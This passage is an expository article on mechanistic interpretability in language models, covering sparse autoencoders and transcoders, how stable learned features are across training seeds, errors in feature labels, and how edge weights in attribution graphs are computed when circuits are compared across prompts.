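# Feature identity and the comparison of circuits across prompts in neural network interpretability

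## Features, circuits and three meanings of "the same"

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers usually state such an explanation as a circuit, which is a small part of the network that accounts for one behaviour, drawn as a graph of internal elements and the connections between them. They find a circuit by studying particular prompts (the texts that the model receives as input), and they would like it to hold for other prompts too. To check, they compare two circuits and decide which elements of one also occur in the other. This is hard because they have to choose what counts as an element, and because "the same element" can mean at least three things, and two elements are often the same in one sense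 but not in another.

### How a transformer processes a prompt

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies a numbered position. The model predicts the next token. At each position it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as a stored code for the token, and each layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and writes to it by linear operations. What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it, so an element in layer 2 can act directly on one in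 layer 20. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The heads move information between positions. A head computes an attention pattern, which sets how much it reads from each position up to its own, and a fixed rule determines what it copies and how it writes the copy. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, so one can study where a head reads apart from what it copies. The pattern depends on the prompt, because the head compares a "query", computed from the vector at the destination, with a "key" computed from the vector at each possible source, and gives the best matches the most weight. An MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted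 sum of the vector's entries, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of two attention heads working together. In the text "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", the surname is split into three tokens, and the correct next token is "urs". A head in an early layer writes, at the position of "urs", that the previous token was "D". A head in a later layer, at the final "D", matches that information to the current token, reads from "urs" and raises the logit for "urs". The later head is an induction head, and the pair is about the simplest circuit there is.

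### From neurons to learned features

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which makes neurons a poor choice for the elements of a circuit inside an MLP, even though they are the obvious candidates. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a LessWrong post, cites an early count by Geva and colleagues in which neurons in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

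The leading explanation is superposition. On this account, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of neuron activations, with the directions only almost at right angles. A space with many dimensions has room for far more almost-perpendicular directions than perpendicular ones. Because the directions are not fully perpendicular, one active concept looks like faint activity in others, but this interference stays low as long as few concepts are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced the effect on purpose by training tiny networks to compress a list of made-up input properties into fewer numbers and then recover the list. Given five properties and two numbers to store them in, a network kept only the two most important properties if all five were usually present. When each property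 was usually absent, the network stored more than two.

The paper itself described it as very unclear how much of this carries over to real models. The case against neurons is also unsettled. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) cites work that traces circuits directly through MLP neurons and finds them sparse enough for the purpose. Still, many researchers now train a second network to separate the overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activations at some point in the model and learns to rebuild them as a sum of a few items from a long list, called a dictionary. Each item is a feature. It has a fixed index, a direction it reads, which determines how active it is, and a direction it writes, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activity.

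A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its features therefore stand in for the layer's computation, whereas an SAE's features only describe a state. The features of a cross-layer transcoder read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and up to 10 million on an 18-layer research model. Replacing the MLP layers with these features gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement had the same top prediction as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right without being very confident.

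A dictionary is an approximation, and its features are products of its training. Some authors also use "feature" for the concept that a model supposedly represents. Using the word for the learned unit is safer, because anyone can look up the unit by its index. This leaves open whether the unit corresponds to a concept.

### Two test tasks

Two artificial tasks recur in experiments on whether prompts share circuits. The first is indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. A typical prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", and the answer is "Kelly", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one on 99.3% of such prompts.

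The two names can come in either order. If A stands for the indirect object (the answer) and B for the subject, the prompt about Jack and Kelly has the order BABA (subject, indirect object, subject, answer). In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer "Justin" comes first, so the order is ABBA. The order matters because a mechanism that always output the second name would be right on every BABA prompt and wrong on every ABBA prompt. Wang and colleagues propose an algorithm that works for both orders. It finds all the names, discards any that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left.

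The second task is literal sequence copying. The prompt contains A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and the model should output D. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, build such prompts out of random tokens, for instance "Category 40 ids node struction Yolk yes Category 40 ids", where the answer is "node". A model is unlikely to have memorised that string, so it has to find the answer in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head by this behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, the head makes the token that followed the current one last time more likely. The task is also useful for comparing circuits because common words can be replaced with rare ones throughout a prompt without changing the task, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) do in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

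### Circuits, and how researchers test them

A model can be treated as a graph whose nodes are its internal elements and whose edges are the influence of one element on another. A circuit is the subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The nodes depend on the method. In a component-level circuit, they are attention heads and MLP blocks. In an attribution graph, which Ameisen and colleagues compute for a single prompt, most nodes are features, each active at one token position, and the rest represent input tokens, output logits and whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The edges are linear effects of one node on another. To make them linear, the method holds the attention patterns fixed at their values on that prompt, so the graph doesn't show why a head attended to one position rather than another. This is a serious gap for the two test tasks, which both depend on where the heads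 attend. In a copying example from Ameisen and colleagues, the prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" early on and ends after a second "Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but omits the match on "Aunt" that led the model there.

To find out whether a node matters, researchers can ablate it, which means removing it or overwriting its value, and measure the change in the output. The result depends on the new value. Wang and colleagues found that setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on its average value. They instead used its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This removes what the head contributes about the particular names and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it outputs a name. Ablation can also make a head look less important than it is. In GPT-2 small, when researchers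 ablate the heads that normally copy the answer to the output, some other heads start copying it instead.

Activation patching takes the new value from another prompt and needs three runs of the model. In the copying task, the clean run uses the ordinary prompt. The corrupt run replaces the repeated A B C with random tokens, leaving nothing to match. The third run repeats one of these with a single node's value taken from the other. The node was necessary if its corrupt value makes the clean run lose the answer, and sufficient if its clean value restores the answer in the corrupt run.

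Most published circuits are task-level, meaning that researchers average such effects over many prompts. Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads for IOI this way, using sentences from 15 templates. But an average can mislead about individual prompts. A head that has a large effect on ABBA prompts and none on BABA prompts gets a middling score, just like a head that helps a little on both. Prompt-level circuits avoid this problem. They include attribution graphs and the circuits of Franco and colleagues, who work out from a single run which earlier outputs made each head attend where it did. However, a prompt-level circuit is evidence about only one prompt. To draw broader conclusions, researchers have to compare it with others and define what counts as a match.

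### Same unit, same content, same effect

In the plainest sense, two prompts use the same feature when they use the same unit, such as when feature 4,112 of a certain dictionary is active on both or head 9 of layer 9 belongs to both circuits. This is easy to check, but it makes sense only within one model and one choice of units. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes an IOI circuit made of SAE features that lines up closely with the one made of heads, even though the two circuits have no units in common. For example, some features match the heads that copy the answer, and others match the induction heads.

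A second reading concerns content, meaning what a unit responds to or what information it carries. Attention heads best show how this differs from identity of unit, because a head copies whatever information is at the positions it attends to. Franco and colleagues report a head in GPT-2 small that does the same job on ABBA and BABA prompts using different incoming information. A third reading concerns effect, meaning what a unit changes in later nodes or in the output. Different units may have the same effect. For example, Bayat Makou and colleagues find circuits with different edges that do the copying task equally well.

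The three meanings can give different answers about whether two prompts share a circuit. In an invented example, a model completes both "In Lyon people speak" and "In Quebec people speak" with "French". On the first prompt, feature 12, which responds to cities in France, is active at "Lyon". Head 5.3 carries its output to the last position, where it activates feature 80, which raises the logit of "French". On the second prompt, feature 47, which responds to places in Canada, is active at "Quebec", and its output also reaches "French" through head 5.3 and feature 80. Compared by units, the circuits share two of four distinct nodes, head 5.3 and feature 80. Compared by content, they share only feature 80, because head 5.3 carries information about France in one case and about Canada in the other. Compared by effect, they match completely, because each step has a counterpart that does the same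 thing to the next step.

Whether features 12 and 47 have the same effect depends on what one measures. If the prompts had asked for the country instead of the language, feature 12 would presumably have pushed towards "France" and feature 47 towards "Canada", so their effects would have been different. A claim that two features have the same effect therefore needs to specify which effect is being compared. A claim that they have the same content needs to specify the level of description, since one can describe what a feature responds to broadly ("places") or narrowly ("cities in France").

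Researchers who work with real dictionaries face this choice all the time. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to complete the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group" and found three features active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so they merged the three by hand into one supernode, a group of nodes that play the same role on the prompt. They point out that a different subset of such features may be active on another prompt. A researcher comparing the two graphs will then see two mechanisms if they match features by index, but one if they group features by role. An explanation found on the first prompt can hold for the second only if there is some way to recognise its parts there.

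## How a feature is defined, and whether retraining finds it again

Matching features by index is safe within one dictionary, because training fixes everything about a feature except how active it is. But a researcher may have misread what a feature responds to, and a second training run on the same model may produce a dictionary with no similar feature.

### What training fixes and what varies

The cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues computes the activations of the features at layer $\ell$ as

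$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream vector at layer $\ell$, at one token position. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ has one row per feature. The dot product of a feature's row with $x^{\ell}$ is the feature's score, which is high when $x^{\ell}$ points in the row's direction. JumpReLU keeps the score if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The result is the feature's activation.

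The features then predict the output of each MLP. The prediction for layer $\ell$ adds up what all features at that layer and earlier ones write to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Each column of a decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ is the vector that one feature at layer $\ell'$ writes to layer $\ell$. In a model with ten layers, a feature in the third layer has one encoder vector and eight decoder vectors, one for each layer from the third to the tenth.

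Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\right\|^2 \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first term measures how far the prediction is from the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$. The second term penalizes every active feature, where $N$ is the number of features per layer and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ concatenates all the decoder vectors of feature $i$. Because tanh levels off at 1, strengthening an already strongly active feature barely increases the penalty, so the penalty roughly counts active features. The constant $c$ sets how soon the penalty levels off, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average token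 activated 235 of the 30 million features.

An SAE has the same parts, but its input and its target are the same vector $h$. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}} \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

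The vectors $b$ are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is the rule that determines which features are active. The oldest rule, ReLU, keeps every positive score, and the loss then includes a penalty on the sum of the activations. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores at each position and doesn't need this penalty.

A feature's index, encoder vector, decoder vectors and threshold don't change after training, so it is the same unit on every prompt. For example, in a model whose stream has only two entries, a feature might have the encoder vector (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 1. If a prompt produces the stream vector (2, 1), the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the feature writes twice its decoder vector. If another prompt produces (1, 0.2), the score is 0.76, which is below the threshold, so the feature writes nothing.

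A small difference in scores can determine whether a feature appears in a graph. Under TopK, a feature's presence depends on the other features' scores as well as its own. The public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open model, keep 16 of 32,768 features at each position. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, switched off single features in SAEs of this kind, and the set of active features in the SAE one layer later changed in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the SAEs. A small difference between two prompts could presumably change the set too. Someone who compares only the lists of active features will treat a feature that narrowly missed the cutoff as completely absent.

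### How a feature gets its label, and how the label goes wrong

Training gives each feature an index number but no description, so Ameisen and colleagues wrote the descriptions by hand. For each feature, they looked at text snippets that activate it, the output tokens whose logits it directly raises or lowers, and the features it connects to. Many features in early layers respond to a particular token, and many in late layers promote one, so these are easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract. The researchers sometimes started with a guess from an automated system, but they generally found human labels more reliable.

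The researchers still made numerous labeling mistakes, which they know because they also studied addition, where anyone can work out the right answer. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to represent "the sum ends in 5", because they had judged it by what came next in the example texts. It actually responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which they write as "_6 + _9". Every such sum ends in 5, so the examples fitted both labels. The labels differ on cases such as 37 + 58, where the sum ends in 5 but the feature should be inactive. A list of the texts that activate the feature most strongly doesn't include those cases.

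To get round this, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with both numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activation at the equals sign on a grid with one number along each side. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" would fill 1,000 squares, arranged in diagonal stripes. A "_6 + _9" feature fills 100 isolated squares, spaced ten apart in both directions (or 200, if it accepts the digits in either order). Because the grid includes every prompt of this form, the plot completely describes the feature's behaviour at the equals sign on these prompts, but it doesn't show how the feature behaves in other kinds of text.

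The encoder formula gives a second check. Suppose a feature reads the two numbers directly, so that its score is one amount for the first number plus another for the second. Then its scores on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must add up to the same total as its scores on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6, so no feature of this type can stand for "the sum is 5". A model needs an intermediate step, which features such as "_6 + _9" provide.

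Addition also exposed subtler labelling errors. The researchers had trouble telling apart features that respond to rough magnitudes at different scales, and telling whether a feature responded only to certain inputs or whether those inputs were simply common in the example texts. Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling to be much worse for concepts such as the many gradations of refusal, where nobody can list every case. Such errors can mislead anyone who compares circuits by their labels. Someone who read the label "the sum ends in 5" would expect to find the feature again on 37 + 58, and its absence would look like a surprising change of mechanism.

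### Matching the features of two dictionaries

Suppose a second team trains a dictionary on the same model and data, and changes only the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. Researchers can't use indices to match features between the two dictionaries, because the features in a dictionary can be reordered without changing what it has learned. To see whether the second run has learned the same features, they have to compare the features' directions.

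The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) use the Hungarian algorithm to pair each feature of one dictionary with a different feature of the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They do this once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors, and count a feature as shared only if it gets the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

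Gerasimov and colleagues use a looser rule. They match each feature to the one with the most similar decoder vector in the other dictionary, even if several features end up with the same match, and again require a similarity of 0.7. Switching to one-to-one matching made little difference, as the sets of matched features overlapped by about 98%.

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in a 512-dimensional space rarely have a cosine above 0.1. But it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, at which one vector accounts for only half of the other's squared length, so calling the weakest matches "the same feature" is generous. Two experiments nonetheless suggest that most matches are real. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the activations of matched features token by token and found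 a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a language model rate how similar the automatic descriptions of paired features were. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 scored 8.3 out of 10 on average, and pairs below about 0.11 scored 1.7. Neither experiment tests whether matched features have the same effect on the rest of the model.

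### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose drew attention to the problem when they found that two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same MLP of Meta's Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. For dictionaries of 32,768 features trained on the smaller Pythia-160M, the share was 42%. The similarities between matched features fell into two clusters, one of features with a close counterpart and one of "orphans" matched to an unrelated feature. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries.

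Some of the orphans are probably junk, since features found in more runs tend to have better descriptions, but others are intelligible. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other run, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second dictionary would have had no reason to suspect that the first feature existed.

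Gerasimov and colleagues asked what the missing features contribute. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

They call a feature stable if this fraction is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. To compare the importance of the two kinds, they removed random groups of each and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often, but removing stable features still did far more damage to both. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those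 of stable ones. Stable features were more often described as covering phrases and broader meanings.

This makes the 30% figure less alarming, because the features that vanish between runs tend to do little individually. They also don't seem to be pure noise. Suppose the model uses a three-dimensional region of its activation space without favouring any particular axes. One run may place its features along three perpendicular directions, and another may place one of its features exactly between them. That feature has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of the three, so it fails the test, although both runs describe the same region. Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues find that the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features account well for another run's unstable features, even though the individual features don't match.

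The researchers also built an artificial dataset with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a shared two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the first group almost perfectly from every seed, but the features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. This proves the mechanism is possible, though the researchers acknowledge that it may not account for every unstable feature in a language model. In GPT-2, the unstable features spread over the equivalent of about 60% of the available dimensions, which is a much looser constraint than a plane.

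As a further control, SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. They had very few stable features, but many of their features still received high scores for their automatic descriptions. A convincing label is therefore poor evidence that a feature will reappear when the SAE is retrained.

The evidence is thinner for transcoders, which attribution graphs use. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained transcoders of different sizes from more than one seed. With 32,000 features, 9,800 had a strong match in another run. With a million features, 22,000 did, which is only about 2% of the dictionary and 14% of all feature activity. Many of the matched features were copies of single MLP neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. Those neurons belong to the model and are the same for every seed, which gives their copies a fixed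 reference that other features lack. Neuron copies make up 78% of the recurring features in the smallest dictionary but slightly under half in the largest, so the counts don't fully support Shabalin and Piotrowski's claim that only such features recur across seeds.

### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of dictionaries to find out which features to trust takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues tested whether a single run contains enough information to tell. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, using three seeds and three values of $k$, the number of features that TopK keeps active. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both other runs. The stable share was 64% at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3% at $k = 256$. At $k = 256$, 69% of the features were never active, but this explains only part of the drop, since just 16% of the active features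 were stable.

The more likely reason is that $k = 256$ hardly imposes sparsity. The stream vector in this model has 512 entries, and 256 active features can reconstruct it in many different ways. Song and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in their own experiments. When $k$ is too large, the SAE can use many different sets of features, but reducing it too far makes the SAE represent concepts inconsistently.

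For each feature, Lim and colleagues then computed six statistics from one run and fitted a simple classifier to predict stability. At $k = 64$, the classifier ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only how often a feature was active gave 61%. The best single predictor, at 82%, was crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear in other runs, which surprised the researchers because they had expected every run to be forced to find the isolated directions.

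In the token-by-token comparison, matched features agreed most in the most crowded regions. This suggests that features in those regions don't pass the 0.7 test simply because another feature is always nearby. Lim and colleagues take the result as evidence against the idea of a shared region with arbitrary axes. But their comparison covers the stable features, and Gerasimov and colleagues proposed the idea for the unstable ones, so both could be right.

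The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance until the researchers rescaled the statistics, after which it reached 77%. Someone with a single dictionary could use the classifier to mark the features in a circuit that are least likely to survive retraining, if the dictionary resembles the ones Lim and colleagues tested.

### Why the figures differ

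| Study | Dictionary | What counts as found again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | 131,000 features, MLP of Llama 3 8B | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | 32,768 features, MLP of Pythia-160M | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 features, residual stream of GPT-2 | Decoder match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
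| Lim and colleagues | 8,192 features, residual stream of Pythia-70M, $k = 64$ | Decoder match in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Song and colleagues | 16,384 features, residual stream of Pythia-160M | Average cosine of all matched pairs | 0.80 |

The last figure is an average cosine, not a percentage of features. Song and colleagues average over all the pairs in the best one-to-one assignment, so a dictionary can score 0.80 with many poor matches. The matching rule affects the result even for a single set of dictionaries. In the GPT-2 experiment, a feature had on average a 75% chance of a match in any one other run, but only 52% of features passed the stricter test.

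The dictionaries also differ, and their size probably affects the shared fraction most. Paulo and Belrose found that this fraction falls as the dictionary grows. The table shows the same trend, though the models and rules also change with size. A higher $k$ also lowers the fraction, while longer training raises it up to a point. In the main GPT-2 setting, the unstable fraction levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion training tokens.

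The studies differ on which activation rule gives more stable features. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU dictionaries more stable than TopK ones on GPT-2, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, with about 80% of ReLU features stable. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent on Pythia-160M. Their ReLU dictionary had many features that were almost never active, and these matched poorly and lowered the average. They also tuned each type of SAE for consistency, which the other teams did not report doing. Choosing ReLU for stability may mean a less accurate reconstruction. In the GPT-2 study, the stable ReLU dictionaries captured 83% to 86% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK at $k = 64$.

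### Whether there is a right dictionary to find

Differences between retrained dictionaries would matter less if one dictionary were correct and the others were failed attempts to find it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) write in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that the features of a correct dictionary would have to be unique, complete (with nothing missing) and atomic (not made of smaller features). They tested for completeness and atomicity.

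To test whether smaller SAEs were complete, the researchers inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the feature duplicated information that was already there. Both happened, and the improvements showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. The experiment also produced the 0.7 similarity threshold that later studies adopted, because in GPT-2 features below it tended to improve the reconstruction. For SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2, the same researchers used 0.4, so the boundary between "same" and "different" evidently has to be set separately for each family of dictionaries.

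One way to test whether the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are atomic is to train a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. In one such test, a feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. The training objective encourages such compound features. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, an SAE can capture them with six features, but a blue square then activates two. With nine features, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one, so the sparsity penalty is lower. Larger dictionaries have room for these combined features, and they also divide broad features into narrower ones.

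Song and colleagues are more hopeful, based on a theorem about when a sparse description is unique. Roughly, if every example is an exact sum of $k$ features, no two different combinations of $k$ features give the same vector, and the data are rich enough, then any two dictionaries that fit perfectly must be identical apart from the order and scale of their features. They argue that TopK training pushes towards these conditions, but real SAEs don't reach them because their reconstructions are imperfect. The theorem also assumes an enormous amount of data, which its formula puts at 940,800 examples for their toy problem with 16 features and $k = 3$. They used 50,000 and still recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.97, so the theorem can't be the whole reason that TopK did well.

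In another of their toy experiments, they gave the SAE twice as many features as the data contained. It matched the true features very well, at 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The extra features let each run learn a different set of good approximations. Runs can therefore agree poorly even when each dictionary is accurate.

Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency alongside reconstruction error and sparsity, and to develop benchmarks for it. Two other proposals build consistency into training. One trains several SAEs at once and pushes them towards agreement, and the other ties each feature to typical points in the data. Song and colleagues object that the first treats the symptom rather than the cause, and that the second may limit what the dictionary can represent. In a simpler approach, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs,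 removed near-duplicates, started a new SAE from the features most likely to reappear, and trained it briefly. The resulting SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Further training moved some of its features back towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

Agreement between training runs is informative about the model only if the runs could have disagreed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so matches between them may partly reflect the shared starting point. A training method that forces two runs to agree raises the same concern.

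### Comparing circuits within one dictionary

If the features change with the seed, so do the graphs built from them. Li tried to map attribution graphs from one seed to another by writing each feature of the first dictionary as a combination of a few features of the second. Much of the graph was lost once each dictionary kept only its active features. Most of the lost part was on features just below the cutoff, so the second dictionary had the relevant directions, but the selection rule left them out of its graph.

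Some parts of a graph may be more likely to reappear after retraining with a different seed. In the last third of the layers, copies of single neurons made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, and the neurons stay the same whatever the seed. The share was lower in the early layers. The seed experiments used SAEs and single-layer transcoders, so it is still unknown how stable the cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues would be.

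The proportion of features that two prompts share therefore depends on both the model and the dictionary. In the invented example of Lyon and Quebec, the dictionary had one feature for cities in France and another for places in Canada, and the two circuits had four distinct nodes between them, two of which they shared. A dictionary trained with another seed might have had a single feature for French-speaking places instead. Both circuits would then consist of the same three nodes, and the overlap would rise from 50% to 100% with no change in the model. Guarding against this means comparing both prompts within one dictionary, repeating the comparison in a second, and checking whether the conclusion holds, even if none of the individual features reappear.

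## How connections between features are measured, on one prompt and across prompts

Two prompts can activate the same features and still differ in how strongly those features act on one another. An edge in an attribution graph measures this strength on one prompt. The strength depends on both fixed weights and the prompt, so comparing edges across prompts requires separating their effects.

### The edge in an attribution graph

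The residual stream is the sum of everything that earlier elements wrote, so it should be possible to divide a target feature's score among those elements. This works only if each contribution reaches the target by linear steps, and three steps in a transformer aren't linear. The MLPs apply a nonlinear function, the attention patterns depend on the stream, and most models normalise the stream by dividing the vector by a measure of its size before a layer reads it.

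Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with transcoder features and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values on the prompt. They also add back, as a constant, whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. On that prompt, every activation and logit then matches the original model exactly. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

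Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much the target's score would rise if that activation rose by one. Written out in full, the weight is

$$w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell_s\le \ell<\ell_t}\left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{c_s,\ell\to c_t,\ell_t}\,W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

The source is in layer $\ell_s$ at token position $c_s$, and the target is in layer $\ell_t$ at position $c_t$. The formula takes each vector the source writes before the target's layer, carries it to the target's layer and position with the matrix $J$, and computes its dot product with the target's encoder vector.

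The matrix $J$ is a sum over every route through the frozen model. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's fixed copying matrix and by its attention weight from one position to the other. A route through two heads therefore multiplies the vector by two attention weights.

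The edges into a feature, including those from input tokens and reconstruction errors, add up to its score. For example, edges of 2.0, 0.9 and −0.6 give a score of 2.3. Because each edge's weight is a derivative, a single backward pass (the procedure that computes gradients during training) gives all the edges into one target. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same algorithm and repeats the pass for every node to build the full graph.

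### The fixed part and the part that depends on the prompt

Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of path from one feature to another. A residual-direct path stays in the residual stream the whole way. An attention-direct path passes through one or more attention heads but no other features. An indirect path passes through other features, so it appears in the graph as a chain of edges. A single edge is the sum of the residual-direct and attention-direct paths between its two nodes. If the nodes are at different token positions, the edge includes only attention-direct paths, because only attention heads move information between positions.

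Ignoring normalisation, a residual-direct path contributes the source's activation times the virtual weight, which is the same on every prompt. If the virtual weight is 0.4 and the source's activation is 5 on one prompt and 1.5 on another, the edges are 2.0 and 0.6.

Suppose the path runs through an attention head, and the source's decoder vector, the head's matrix and the target's encoder vector combine to give a fixed weight of 0.5. The source's activation is 4 on both prompts. On the first prompt the head puts 0.9 of its attention on the source's position, and on the second it puts 0.1 there. The edges are 0.5 × 4 × 0.9 = 1.8 and 0.5 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.2. The fixed weight is the same on both prompts, but the first edge is nine times the second. If a researcher drops weak edges to make the graphs readable, the connection may remain in only the first graph.

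*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* gives an example of the fixed part of a connection in a real model. Goodfire's researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible completion is a number above 11. They selected features from the graph for the 1711 prompt, then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years. For each feature, they computed its direct effect on the logit of every two-digit answer. This effect is the feature's activation times the dot product of two fixed vectors, the sum of the feature's decoder vectors and the output vector for that answer.

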